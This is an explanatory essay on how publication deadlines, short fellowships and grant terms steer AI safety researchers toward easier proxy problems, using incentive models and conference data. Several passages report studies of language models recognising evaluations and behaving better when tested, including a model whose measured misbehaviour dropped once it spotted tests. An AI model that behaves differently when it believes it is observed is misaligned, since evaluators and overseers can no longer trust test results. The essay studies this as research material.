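# How publication deadlines, short fellowships and career pressures shape the choice of problems in AI safety research

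## How deadlines and short posts can change the problem a researcher works on

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A large part of it, alignment research, deals with systems that might pursue something other than what their makers intend. In *Our priority research areas*, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and funds outside work, challenges researchers to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and to design systems that do not attempt them. The systems that worry researchers most do not exist yet, so researchers are largely free to decide what to study now. They often choose with a deadline in view, and critics of the field suspect that this leads researchers to easier problems than the ones they care about.

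### Four clocks

A researcher's career clock is the time left before the next application, renewal or hiring decision that depends on visible results. Four kinds of career clock are common in AI safety, and one person may face several at once.

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the main deadlines are those of three general ones, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* gave 6 May as the deadline for full papers and 24 September as the date of decisions. ICLR closed submissions on 25 September and decides on 16 December, and ICML plans to close submissions on 22 January 2027. A main deadline therefore falls about every four months. In *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning* (2020), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio put the interval at roughly two months for his own group, which also publishes in computer vision and language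 processing. Each conference requires a finished paper with results that reviewers can judge, and a team that ICLR rejects will have five weeks to rework its paper for ICML.

Fellowships bring newcomers into the field for a few months under an experienced mentor. MATS, which runs in Berkeley and London, lasts ten to twelve weeks and ends with a symposium where fellows present their work. LASR Labs gives its teams one week to choose a project and twelve to write and submit a paper. Most fellows at Pivotal, which advertises its programme in the post *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, complete a paper or report of ten to twenty pages. Some fellows get funding to continue for more months in an extension phase. At MATS the extension begins about two weeks after the main programme ends, so a fellow who wants it has to show promise well within the first three months.

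A PhD lasts longer, but students usually build their dissertations from conference papers, so they still work to the four-month cycle. According to the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, people who earned a US doctorate in these subjects in 2024 had taken a median of 5.7 years from entering the doctoral programme, a figure that excludes those who left without finishing. Bengio estimated that a machine learning PhD ended with at least 50% more papers than it had twenty or thirty years before.

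Grants vary most. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, a fund with government, company and charitable backers, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Its guidance for applicants, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), recommended projects of six to 24 months, or four to six months where the institute paid directly. The fund pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on milestones, which are outputs such as papers, code, experiments or prototypes promised by a set date. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offered one to three years. EA Funds is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, which expects its grants to be typically below $150,000 and to be "tolerant of failure".

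### Proxy problems, scoping and substitution

When a question would take longer to answer than a researcher has, they can work on a proxy problem, an easier problem whose answer they hope will carry over to the original one. Alignment researchers would need proxies even with unlimited time. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies what goes on inside models, argues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers can rarely study their real goal directly, because it concerns future models that will differ from today's in many ways.

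Scoping means narrowing a question to fit the available time and resources while keeping track of what is left out. Researchers in every science do this. A project on one model and one kind of task can be excellent work if the researchers state those limits and give some reason to expect the same result for other models and tasks.

Problem substitution means working on a proxy problem and treating its answer as an answer to the original question. The experiments may be the same as in a well-scoped project, but substitution begins when researchers stop checking whether the proxy still tracks the original question. Google DeepMind's team proposes that researchers ask themselves, before starting, whether success on the proxy would really make them believe they had moved closer to the goal. Its example of a proxy that fails this check is a lie detector that catches a model only when the model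 openly writes that it should lie. Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) and still miss every strategic deception.

The team has had this problem in its own work. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into parts that people can hope to interpret, and scored them by how accurately they rebuilt that activity from a small number of parts. The scores improved, but looking back, the team could not say what a somewhat lower error meant for anyone's understanding of a model. It learned far more from trying the tools on concrete tasks, some of which they did poorly. The team blamed its measure of progress. Since well-funded researchers at a large company can also end up working on a proxy, finding that a ten-week project did so is weak evidence that the short schedule was the cause.

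### Three routes from a short clock to an easier problem

Researchers may choose an easier question from the start. Bengio described students who came to him two months before a deadline to ask for an idea that would fit into two months. To find out how common this is, an investigator would compare proposals from similar people who had different amounts of time. Ideally, a funder would have assigned the time at random, because people who like quick questions may also prefer short programmes. The investigator would also have to ask why each person chose their question. Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor, has a policy of identifying what stands in the way of a good outcome and then working on the problems that are tractable on today's models, meaning those likely to yield a definite result with the time, skill and tools available. A fellow who follows this policy picks an easier question for a reason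 that a longer fellowship would not remove.

Other researchers start with the hard question and trim it as the deadline nears. They might plan to compare how five models behave over weeks of real use and end up giving one model a questionnaire. A reader can see this by comparing a project's dated proposal, drafts and final paper. MATS fellows, for example, traditionally submit a research plan midway, which a reader could compare with what they present at the end. If the deadline caused the cuts, they should cluster in the last weeks, whereas a failed experiment can force a cut at any time. A reader can also use these records to distinguish scoping, where the claim in the abstract shrinks along with the experiments, from substitution, where the experiments shrink but the claim does not.

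The field could also shift toward easier problems without any researcher changing their question. People with hard questions may have nothing to show when their support comes up for renewal, and leave, while people with easier questions stay and train the next intake. John Wentworth, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), treats this kind of selection as the largest part of his explanation of why the field concentrates on easy problems. A survey of published papers would miss this, since the papers come from those who stayed. To detect it, an investigator needs a record of everyone who entered and what they set out to study, and a comparison group of similar people whose support did not depend on early results.

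How much a longer fellowship would help depends on which route is at work. Doubling a fellowship's length should reduce trimming, but it would do much less for the people who leave if someone still counts their results at the end.

### One question at four lengths

The researcher and the four choices in the following example are invented. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model that behaves well in tests would keep behaving well once testing stops. Developers rely on tests when they decide whether to release a model, and there is good reason to worry. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests dropped to zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model had become much better at recognising tests. After researchers partly suppressed that recognition inside the model, the rate was roughly 8%.

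| Time | The question in a form that fits | What must hold for the answer to carry back |
|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks | Can today's models tell records of tests from records of real use? | Models that recognise a test act on it |
| One conference cycle, about four months | Do today's models behave worse when researchers remove the signs of a test? | The model takes the altered test for real use |
| A PhD, five to six years | Which kinds of training produce models that behave well only in tests, and which methods expose them? | Models trained to do this on purpose resemble models that come to do it by themselves |
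| Ten years | Over several generations of models, how well did tests before release predict conduct afterwards? | Monitored use counts as untested use, and the next generation resembles the last |

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a real project from the winter 2026 cohort of LASR Labs, closely resembles the ten-week version. The team gathered 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, showed them to twelve models, and asked each model which kind each record was. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

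Those numbers bear on the original question only if models act differently when they recognise a test, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it vary independently, and that Knecht and colleagues found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do. Low scores would also have been more informative than high ones. Li and colleagues point out that a model that cannot spot a test even when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted, so a low score would have removed one reason for doubt if the model answered honestly, which they did not test. The scores were high, so the original question remains open.

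Li and colleagues treated this as a question of scope. They state that they do not address whether models act on the recognition, and they list it among the open problems. They left it out because methods for measuring it are still immature, which is a defensible judgement about tractability. They also thank programme staff for making sure they stepped back and rethought their questions, so a thirteen-week programme can leave room for that. Others could still make the substitution later, for instance if a developer presented a model that scored 0.76 as more trustworthy outside tests than one that scored 0.89.

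With four months, a team could measure behaviour itself. It would give a model the same tasks twice, once with the usual signs of a test and once without them, and compare the misbehaviour. But the model may still recognise the second condition as a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models told they were dealing with real users still indicated that they were being tested 15% to 55% of the time, depending on the model and context. If the team then found no difference between its two conditions, it could not tell whether the model behaves the same in tests and in real use or had recognised both conditions as tests. The team could suppress the recognition directly inside the model, as Anthropic's researchers did, but it would then have to show that the change in behaviour came from the lost recognition and not from a side effect of the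 intervention. Google DeepMind's team calls this a core difficulty.

A doctoral student has time to attack that difficulty. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during tests as it did with real users. Because they had trained the behaviour in, they knew what the right answer was. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also describes this work. Over five years, a student could repeat the experiment with many kinds of training and compare the results with models that developed the behaviour without being deliberately trained to. This breadth matters because safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure, as *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues from eight experiments on 37 open models.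 But a long project also risks becoming outdated. In *Position*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) estimate that a piece of AI research often has a life of less than seven months, and a student who starts now would finish around 2032 with early chapters about models that few people still use.

The ten-year programme would come closest to addressing the original question. Its staff would need developers' records of how released models behaved, and they would write down their predictions before each release. They still could not see how a model behaves when unobserved, because measuring its behaviour in real use requires watching it, and a capable model might notice. Nor could they rule out that the next generation of models will have opportunities to misbehave that earlier ones lacked. But the extra years would give them time to make several predictions and find out when they were wrong. The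 ten-week fellow can only state the assumption and leave it for someone else to test, which is a good division of labour as long as someone else has the time.

### The kinds of evidence

Mathematical models of research careers use assumed incentives to predict what a self-interested researcher would choose. They can show that short time limits would favour easier problems under stated conditions, but data are needed to measure the size of the effect. Records kept by conferences, programmes and funders show the actual time limits, rules and outputs, but contain almost nothing about projects that nobody dared to propose. Evidence about those projects has to come from researchers' own accounts, which also provide the most direct evidence of motives, although the people who write them are not a random sample of the field.

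Researchers can randomly assign deadlines or grant lengths in an experiment to isolate their effects, but usually only with small tasks or hypothetical choices. Studies of actual careers and grants involve real stakes and follow people for years. They depend on a good comparison group, and many of them cover sciences where results stay current much longer than in AI.

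## Mathematical models of effort, risk and time in research

A short deadline can strongly favour an easy problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hard problem takes three years on average to yield a result and an easy one takes eight weeks. Suppose also that the chance of a result in the next week is the same however long the researcher has already worked. The chance of at least one result within a time t is then 1 − e^(−t/m), where m is the average wait. Over ten weeks, this is about 6% for the hard problem and 71% for the easy one. A researcher who needs a result by then should choose the hard problem only if its result is worth at least about 11.5 times as much.

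| Time available | Chance of a hard result | Chance of an easy result | Value a hard result needs, in easy results, if one result is enough | The same, if every result counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks | 6% | 71% | 11.5 | 19.5 |
| Six months | 15% | 96% | 6.3 | 19.5 |
| Two years | 49% | nearly 100% | 2.1 | 19.5 |
| Five years | 81% | nearly 100% | 1.2 | 19.5 |

If one good result is enough, five years almost removes the bias. But in that time the easy line of work yields about 32 results on average, and the hard one fewer than two. A hiring committee that counts papers will prefer the easy line unless it values a hard result as much as 19.5 easy ones. That figure is the ratio of the average wait for a hard result to the average wait for an easy one, so it is the same for a ten-week fellowship as for a PhD. More time helps only to the extent that evaluators judge researchers by their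 best work.

Assuming a constant rate overstates the chance of solving the hard problem quickly, since researchers usually solve hard problems in steps. If this one took three steps, each averaging a year, the chance of finishing within ten weeks would be about one in a thousand. The chance within five years would be 88%, slightly higher than under the constant rate. However, researchers can sometimes publish the steps, and they can divide their time between problems. Under the constant rate, someone who spent half of the five years on each problem could expect about 16 easy results and would still have a 57% chance of a hard one.

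### Paying people to explore

The example takes the rewards as given, whereas Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, asked which rewards an employer should offer to get someone to try new methods. The model has two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each, the worker can use a conventional method with a known chance of success, try a new method with an unknown chance, or shirk. The new method is less likely to work at first, but a single success would make it look better than the conventional one. A worker who explores, which means testing new approaches instead of refining ones known to work, tries the new method once, keeps it if it works and returns to the conventional one if it does not.

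Even when pay is not a factor, exploration needs time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the conventional method works 50% of the time and the new one has a 40% chance, which would rise to 80% after one success. With only one period left, the conventional method is the better choice. Over two periods, exploring yields an average of 1.02 successes, compared with 1.00 for the conventional method. Over ten periods, it yields almost six, compared with five, because the explorer can use a good discovery nine more times.

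Pay complicates this because the employer sees successes and failures but not what the worker tried. Paying for each success works well if the employer wants the conventional method, but it discourages exploration because the conventional method is more likely to succeed early. In Manso's model, the best contract for exploration therefore pays nothing for an early success followed by a failure. It pays for two successes, because a worker who has found a better method is more likely to succeed again. It also pays for a failure followed by a success, so that a worker who fails early still has a reason to work. If the new method is very likely to fail at first and the conventional one is tempting enough, the employer should even pay for the early failure, and add a large reward for later success to discourage idling.

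The explorer's plan also depends on finding out whether the first attempt worked. An employer who can judge this better than the worker has to tell them. (For the conventional method, which the worker would repeat in any case, Manso finds that saying nothing is better.) The theory is therefore an argument for early assessment and against early punishment. A review after ten weeks fits it well, provided a fellow who reports a dead end can stay on.

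A series of short contracts does worse than one long contract. The employer has to settle the worker's pay after the first period, before learning whether an early success came from a better method. Paying for success at that point encourages the worker to use the conventional method, and paying for failure encourages them to shirk. When the new method requires enough extra effort from the worker, no series of short contracts will produce exploration. Manso gives academic tenure, and the protected years that universities usually grant before the tenure decision, as examples of long commitments that solve this problem.

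In this theory, the case for job security depends on the workers. The threat of dismissal after a failure deters both shirking and exploration, so the employer has to weigh whether workers are more tempted to shirk or to play safe. The employer should be quicker to dismiss workers inclined to idle than the prospects of the next period would justify, and slower to dismiss those inclined to play safe. If most AI safety fellows would work hard unsupervised, that is an argument for longer commitments.

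Manso's model allows only for success or failure, and he notes that if exploration could produce a big early success, a good contract might reward that too. Ederer and Manso's laboratory experiment in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* supports the basic idea. They found more innovation under contracts that tolerate early failure and reward later success than under fixed wages or ordinary performance pay.

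### Why hidden effort leads to safe projects

Academic science has no single employer, and researchers largely set their own terms through the customs by which they award jobs and prestige. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, modelled the terms they would choose. In this model, each researcher carries out one study and decides how hard to work and how much research risk to take. Research risk is the chance that a study yields nothing publishable even at full effort. Riskier studies yield more valuable results when they succeed. Effort itself makes the researcher worse off, but risk itself does not.

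The community sees how valuable each result is and sets a reward for each level of value, including zero. Its total budget grows with the field's output. Researchers are risk-averse because an extra unit of reward matters less to them the more they already have.

If the community could observe effort and risk, it would give the same reward to everyone who did the agreed work. A researcher with nothing to publish would have been unlucky, and everyone would take as much risk as is best for science at their level of effort. Gross and Bergstrom show that this also holds if the community can observe effort but not risk, so the problem is hidden effort. When effort is hidden, a failed study might mean that the researcher took a bold risk or that they did very little, and treating everyone equally would reward idleness. To get people to work, the community has to reward a publishable result more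 than no result. But this also makes risky studies less attractive, since they are the most likely to end with nothing to publish.

The community could restore the balance with very large rewards for major discoveries. With a limited budget, that would leave much less for everyone else, so researchers prefer more equal rewards, even though these lead to safer science. In one numerical example, successful studies with risk r have an average value of r, so average output at full effort is r(1 − r). This peaks at 0.25, when half of all studies fail. Under the rewards researchers would choose, output is about 0.203, almost a fifth lower, because they take less risk and work less. A planner who put output first could reach 0.25, but the researchers would be worse off.

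Gross and Bergstrom proved that researchers take too little risk when effort affects only the chance of getting a publishable result. They have no proof for the more realistic case in which effort also improves the published results, but a second numerical example gives the same result. They also assume that all researchers are alike and that each has only one study, so nobody can offset a risky study with a safer one or salvage something useful from a failure.

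The model contains no deadline, but having less time has the same effect as extra risk. The hard problem in the opening example has a 94% chance of yielding nothing in ten weeks and a 19% chance in five years, so it is much riskier for a fellow than for a PhD student. One advantage of fellowships is that a mentor who meets a fellow every week can see how hard they work, which in the model would remove the reason to penalise failure. Gross and Bergstrom would answer that careers depend on a wider community that sees only the CV. The mentor's knowledge would therefore help most in programmes where the mentor also influences further funding.

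The result depends heavily on how researchers value career rewards. In the model of *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (2025), concern for reputation does not make experts cautious if the safe project reveals nothing about their ability, successes and failures are equally visible, and each gain in reputation is worth at least as much to them as the one before. A fellow with savings who needs one spectacular result to get a permanent post might therefore gamble on a hard problem, while a fellow who will lose their income without a paper probably will not.

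### Selection without anyone intending it

A field can also drift toward quick work when nobody responds to incentives. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated 100 laboratories that never cheat or change their methods. Each laboratory puts some effort, on a scale from 1 to 100, into avoiding false results, and laboratories that put in more effort start fewer studies. One in ten new hypotheses is true, and findings about new hypotheses are published only if they are positive. At each step an old laboratory closes, and a successful one founds a new laboratory that inherits its methods with small random changes.

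The equations in "The Natural Selection of Bad Science" give careless laboratories a large advantage in publishing. A laboratory at the starting effort level of 75 begins a study in 62.5% of time steps and wrongly confirms 5% of the false hypotheses it tests. A laboratory at the lowest effort level begins a study at every step and wrongly confirms 67%. If 10% of tested hypotheses are true and both laboratories detect 80% of those, the careless one publishes almost nine times as many papers, but about 88% of its papers are false, compared with 36% for the careful one.

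In the simulations, careless laboratories took over even when half of all studies were replications and the original laboratory's penalty for a failed replication was 100 times the reward for a new paper. Some careless laboratories escaped detection by luck, and those had the best records. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description. They found a coding error in the original that had distorted how the habit of replicating spreads, but the main conclusion still held.

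Smaldino and McElreath modelled carelessness. They extended the argument to hard problems only in words, suggesting that people who pursue a difficult question may find themselves without jobs if it takes years to produce publishable results. Wentworth's explanation of why alignment researchers concentrate on easy problems has the same structure. The extension is plausible because the mechanism requires only that some valuable kind of work produces fewer papers per year and that publication records determine who trains the next generation. The second condition may hold less strongly where people work in large teams. *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026) argues that the growth of teams changes how to understand the model's assumptions, and Smaldino and McElreath note that contributing a little to many projects yields more papers than contributing a lot to a few.

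Pressure to publish can reward careful work. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) modelled laboratories that could put effort into theory to pick hypotheses that were more likely to be true. In one set of simulations, the chance that a hypothesis was true rose from 1% toward 25% as a laboratory put in more effort. Careful work then became stable, because a laboratory that cut corners also tested worse hypotheses and published less. When every laboratory got the better hypotheses without effort, careless laboratories again had the advantage. The model is less encouraging for hard problems, because its laboratories succeed by choosing hypotheses that are more likely to be true, and a researcher who follows that rule will avoid long shots.

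In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, O'Connor (2019) used the same kind of model to study risk. In the simulations, half of the 100 laboratories start out conservative, which means they succeed 80% of the time and earn one unit of credit for each success. The others take risks, so they succeed less often, at rates that vary between laboratories, but earn more for each success. O'Connor found that selection often favours risk-takers who earn much less on average than the conservative laboratories.

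The next generation comes from the top of the field, so risk-taking can spread even though most risk-takers do badly, provided that students inherit their laboratory's success rate. In one of O'Connor's settings, where a risky success earns seven units, the average risky laboratory earns about 0.36 units per round and a conservative one earns 0.8, but the best possible risky laboratory earns 1.26. Fiercer competition strengthens the effect because it leaves room only for the best performers. This counts against the common view that competition for posts makes scientists cautious.

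The result changes when students do not inherit their teachers' success. Someone who documents salamander ecology can train a student to document more of it, but a student of Einstein may have no comparable idea. When O'Connor drew a new success rate for each student of a risk-taker, conservative science tended to take over. This suggests that a hard line of alignment research will last longer if its founders can turn it into methods others can use.

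O'Connor warns that the model leaves out the fact that young researchers often have to publish within a short period to get a job, which might favour dependable projects. The opening example shows how this time pressure interacts with competition. Suppose 100 fellows work on the hard problem and 100 on the easy one. After ten weeks, about six of the first group and 71 of the second have a result. If a programme keeps only five people and ranks a hard result above any number of easy ones, all five will probably come from the hard problem. If it keeps 50, about 44 will come from the easy one. Strong competition can therefore favour work on hard problems even when time is short, but only if the judges recognise a hard result.

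*Science Utopia?* (2026) used language models to simulate research careers under different strategies. Explorers had 29.8% of their papers accepted, compared with 37.2% for cautious explorers and 39.2% for those who stayed with what they knew. Explorers were also the least likely to produce a high-impact paper, so they lacked the large rewards that drive O'Connor's result. Simulated worlds with many explorers began with a wider spread of topics but later lost more researchers and became less diverse. These results are weak evidence about human reviewers because language models played all the parts, but they show how much depends on whether bold work earns more credit when it succeeds.

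### When nobody can yet tell what a result is worth

Currie argues in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* that research on existential risks, particularly those from new technologies, needs a kind of creativity that science does not currently reward. The models offer several reasons why science might fail to reward it, but they assume that someone can judge a result by the time rewards are due. In Manso's model, the employer sees success or failure at the end of each period, and in Gross and Bergstrom's, the community sees the value of every result.

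Alignment researchers often have no such judge. The value of a study on whether models recognize tests depends on whether future models act on that recognition, and it may take years to find out. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a milder form of this problem in science generally, where it can be hard to establish the importance of exploratory work before people understand its implications.

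In the opening example, suppose the hard result is worth 30 easy ones, but evaluators only sometimes recognise this and otherwise treat it as one ordinary result. A fellow with ten weeks who needs one result should then choose the hard problem only if the chance of recognition is above 36%. If evaluators instead count every result, the chance has to be above 64%, however long the fellow has.

The remedies also work less well when the value of research becomes clear only later. Large prizes for major discoveries work only if someone can identify the discoveries, and fierce competition favours whatever the judges can measure, which may be papers or benchmark scores. Feedback is also less reliable, because a mentor can confirm that an experiment worked but not that it will matter for models that do not exist yet. The fellow then learns how to do better on the proxy problem, as Google DeepMind's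 team did when it improved the scores of its sparse autoencoders. Evidence about what a researcher tried is easier to get, and Manso notes that an employer with such evidence, even if imperfect, should base part of the researcher's pay on it. A mentor may be able to tell whether a fellow made a serious attempt at a hard problem years before anyone knows what the attempt was worth.

The models can explain why people choose proxy problems, but not why problem substitution goes unnoticed. They also leave out competition to publish the same finding first, which the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein have modelled separately.

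The models also count a result as equally useful whenever it arrives. In AI safety, an answer may be useful only if it comes before developers build the systems it concerns. If those systems are two years away, a researcher on the hard problem has a 49% chance of finishing in time, even with a permanent post. Part of the pressure to choose quicker questions would then come from the pace of AI development, and a longer grant would not remove that part.

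## Submission cycles and reviewer demands at machine learning conferences

For AI safety researchers who publish at conferences, submission deadlines determine how long they can work before anyone judges the results. The three main conferences have deadlines about four months apart, but one conference often announces its decisions only days before the next one's deadline.

| Conference | Papers due | Decisions | Time left before the next main deadline |
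|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 24 September 2025 | 25 January 2026 | 3 days |
| ICML 2026 | 28 January 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 6 days |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 1 day |
| ICLR 2027 | 25 September 2026 | 16 December 2026 | 37 days |

The dates come from the *Call for Papers* for ICLR 2026, a tentative timeline that ICML gave its reviewers, and the later calls from NeurIPS and ICLR. The last gap ends on 22 January 2027, the deadline that Huang, Mairal and colleagues announced in *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*.

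### How a rejected paper moves on

Authors can submit the same paper to three conferences in a year. If ICLR rejected it in January 2026, they had three days until the ICML deadline. After an ICML rejection they had six days until the NeurIPS deadline, and after a NeurIPS rejection they had one day until the next ICLR deadline. They could start revising earlier because reviews arrive before decisions; ICLR, for example, released its reviews on 11 November 2025, eleven weeks before the ICML deadline.

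The timing was most awkward for authors moving a paper from NeurIPS to ICLR. ICLR does not accept papers under review elsewhere, and its abstracts were due by 18 September 2026, six days before NeurIPS announced its decisions. Authors who had waited for the NeurIPS decision could instead submit to AISTATS, a smaller conference, where abstracts were due by 29 September and papers by 6 October.

Correcting a figure or adding a comparison takes only a few days, so a resubmitted paper usually keeps its original question. Deadlines therefore matter most when a team decides what to work on. Lee (2018) made this argument in *Submit to journals*, when the deadlines fell in October, February and May. A three-month project that misses its deadline and rolls over to the next takes six months, but a project planned for six months would have asked a different kind of question. Lee wanted more foundational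 work, such as developing metrics or defining what it means for a model to be interpretable. Lee also considered whether researchers would finish even faster without deadlines, because the field is so competitive, but doubted it after seeing how many colleagues were in the office past midnight.

Chen and colleagues observe that after a first rejection, a paper is often no longer novel enough for a later committee, because other groups have moved on in the meantime. A slow project on a question that few others are studying would hold its value better under these conditions than a quick project on a popular topic, so this pressure does not always favour the easy problem.

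### The odds of acceptance

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 11,672 | 3,703 | 31.7% |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |

The first two rows come from the tracking site Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary* and *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*. The others come from the conference organisers' own publications, which are NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), a retrospective by ICLR (2026) and a fact sheet by ICML (2026). ICLR's 27.4% is a share of all valid submissions, including 5,042 that authors withdrew. ICLR accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers that received a decision.

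Submissions to machine learning conferences have recently grown much faster. NeurIPS 2026 received around 40,000, according to the machine learning researcher Colin Raffel. Hiemstra (2026) reports 60,000 for ICLR 2027, more than in all earlier years of the conference combined.

Chance plays a large part in which papers are accepted. In 2014 NeurIPS gave some papers to two independent committees, and Lee reports that they disagreed on 25.9% of them. The conference was accepting about 22.5% of papers at the time, so two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on about 35%. Bengio concluded that authors who keep resubmitting will eventually get a paper accepted. When ICML began asking authors to rank their own submissions in 2026, it warned that noisy scores encourage people to submit more borderline papers and hope to get lucky.

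A rough calculation suggests that spending a year on one project is riskier than completing several short ones. Suppose that every submission has a 27% chance of acceptance. A student who finishes a new project for each of the year's three deadlines, and resubmits any rejected papers, can get up to six decisions and has an 85% chance of at least one acceptance. A student who spends the year on a single project gets one decision, at the last deadline, and that paper would need an 85% chance of acceptance to be as safe a choice. The calculation overstates the first student's chance, because a weak paper is still weak when it is resubmitted. But even without resubmissions, three papers would give a 61% chance of at least one acceptance.

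### What has changed since 2020

In 2020, Bengio described students asking for ideas that would take two months. He complained that deadlines led people to submit half-finished work and then, if a committee accepted it, to start the next paper instead of fixing the last one. Students hurried partly because they feared that someone elsewhere was working on the same thing. Bengio believed that some of the most important advances had come from a slower process. This testimony from one senior researcher is good evidence that some students chose problems to fit a deadline, but it doesn't show how many did.

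Bengio proposed that researchers send papers to a fast journal first, and that conferences then choose from those the journal accepts. A small part of this has happened. NeurIPS (2026) invited presentations of 88 papers from three journals at this year's conference. Its main track accepted 5,290 papers the year before, so the journal route remains marginal.

Bengio recommended "Slow Science" in his post, and ICLR now uses the same phrase in its call for 2027, asking experienced authors for their "slow science". It urges them to be ambitious instead of repeating the kind of project they would have submitted five years ago and could now finish in half the time. ICLR has also begun to limit how many papers each author may submit. However, the main deadlines are no further apart, so a student who needs an accepted paper this year has no more time between them than before.

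### What 4.5 papers a year means

Chen and colleagues tried to measure the pressure to publish. They report that output in AI doubled within a decade to more than 4.5 papers per person a year, over twice the rate in other parts of computer science. They calculated this rate by dividing the number of papers by the number of "effective" faculty, although their abstract calls it a rate per author. A professor who works in several areas counts as a fraction of a person in each. The paper and faculty counts come from CSRankings, a database of publications by university computer scientists.

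The number of papers per professor does not account for how many students share the research. A professor with three students who each lead 1.5 papers a year would reach 4.5, as would a professor with six students who each lead 0.75. A student would spend eight months on each paper in the first group and sixteen in the second. The figure could therefore double because research groups had doubled in size, with nobody working any faster.

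Chen and colleagues link the rising rate to incremental papers and to chasing the best score on a benchmark. Their calculation cannot test that link because it counts papers without recording their research questions. To test it, someone would have to sort papers from different years by how difficult or ambitious their questions are, preferably without knowing the year. Chen and colleagues also analyzed 405 discussions on a machine learning forum and found that 71% were negative in tone, which suggests that many participants are unhappy with conferences. But people with complaints are more likely to start such discussions, and unhappy researchers may still choose hard problems.

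### What reviewers ask for

Deadlines limit how long a project can take, and reviewers influence what it has to contain. ICLR describes two criteria in a post on its policies for 2027. The first, which the organisers call mostly objective, is whether convincing evidence supports the main claims. The second, which they call entirely subjective, is whether the finding is new, unexpected and important. They also acknowledge that the true impact of research often takes years to become visible, while universities and funders use publication as an earlier signal. Reviewers of a paper on a risk from future models have to judge its importance by the taste of a community that mostly works on other things.

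Published papers give some indication of what reviewers value. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) annotated 100 highly cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS, published in 2008–09 and 2018–19. They identified 59 values that authors used to justify or assess their work. The most frequent were performance, generalisation, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty. Only 15% of the papers explained how the project met a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. Authors chose to display these values, and the papers later became famous, so the findings are an indirect guide to what reviewers demanded. But they suggest why a safety researcher might expect a method with a better score to be accepted more easily than an argument that existing methods will fail.

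In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticised papers that fail to separate explanation from speculation, or that report an improvement without finding out which of several changes produced it. One of their explanations was that reviewers excuse weak arguments when a paper has strong scores, which they connected to the submission cycle. A reviewer who sees the flaws may still accept the paper, because the authors can submit it unchanged to the next conference, where reviewers may miss them.

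Many reviewer requests make a paper's answer more reliable without changing its question. In the four-month project described earlier, a team compares how models behave with and without the signs of a test. One hypothetical reviewer might ask the team to add three more models, to show whether the result holds beyond the first. Another might ask for a baseline that rewords the tasks but keeps the signs of a test, to rule out that the rewording itself changed the behaviour. But a third might find the comparison too slight and ask for a training method that reduces misbehaviour more than existing methods do. The team would then be working on a different problem, and would have a reason to treat a falling misbehaviour score as success even if the models had only become better at spotting tests.

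ICLR's rules make the third kind of request hard to satisfy within one round. For the 2027 conference, authors have two weeks to discuss and revise. Software marks what they changed, and reviewers may disregard a revision that departs too far from the original. If reviewers push authors toward another question, the change should show up between one submission and the next. ICLR publishes rejected and withdrawn papers along with their reviews, so a reader could compare a rejected safety paper with the version its authors later published elsewhere. A handful of such comparisons would only illustrate how the process works, and they would miss every author who guessed what reviewers wanted and chose the less risky question before writing anything.

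NeurIPS has tried to widen what reviewers reward. *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) reports that authors at NeurIPS 2026 chose a contribution type, and reviewers had to judge novelty relative to that type. The categories accommodate negative results and infrastructure. This could help a team that spends four months showing that a promising safety method does not work, if reviewers follow the instruction.

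*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML 2026 that compared reviewers who could use AI in limited ways with reviewers who could not use it at all. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers barred from using AI admitted to using it anyway. The assigned policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions, although this much rule-breaking would have hidden part of any effect.

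### Safety benchmarks that track general capability

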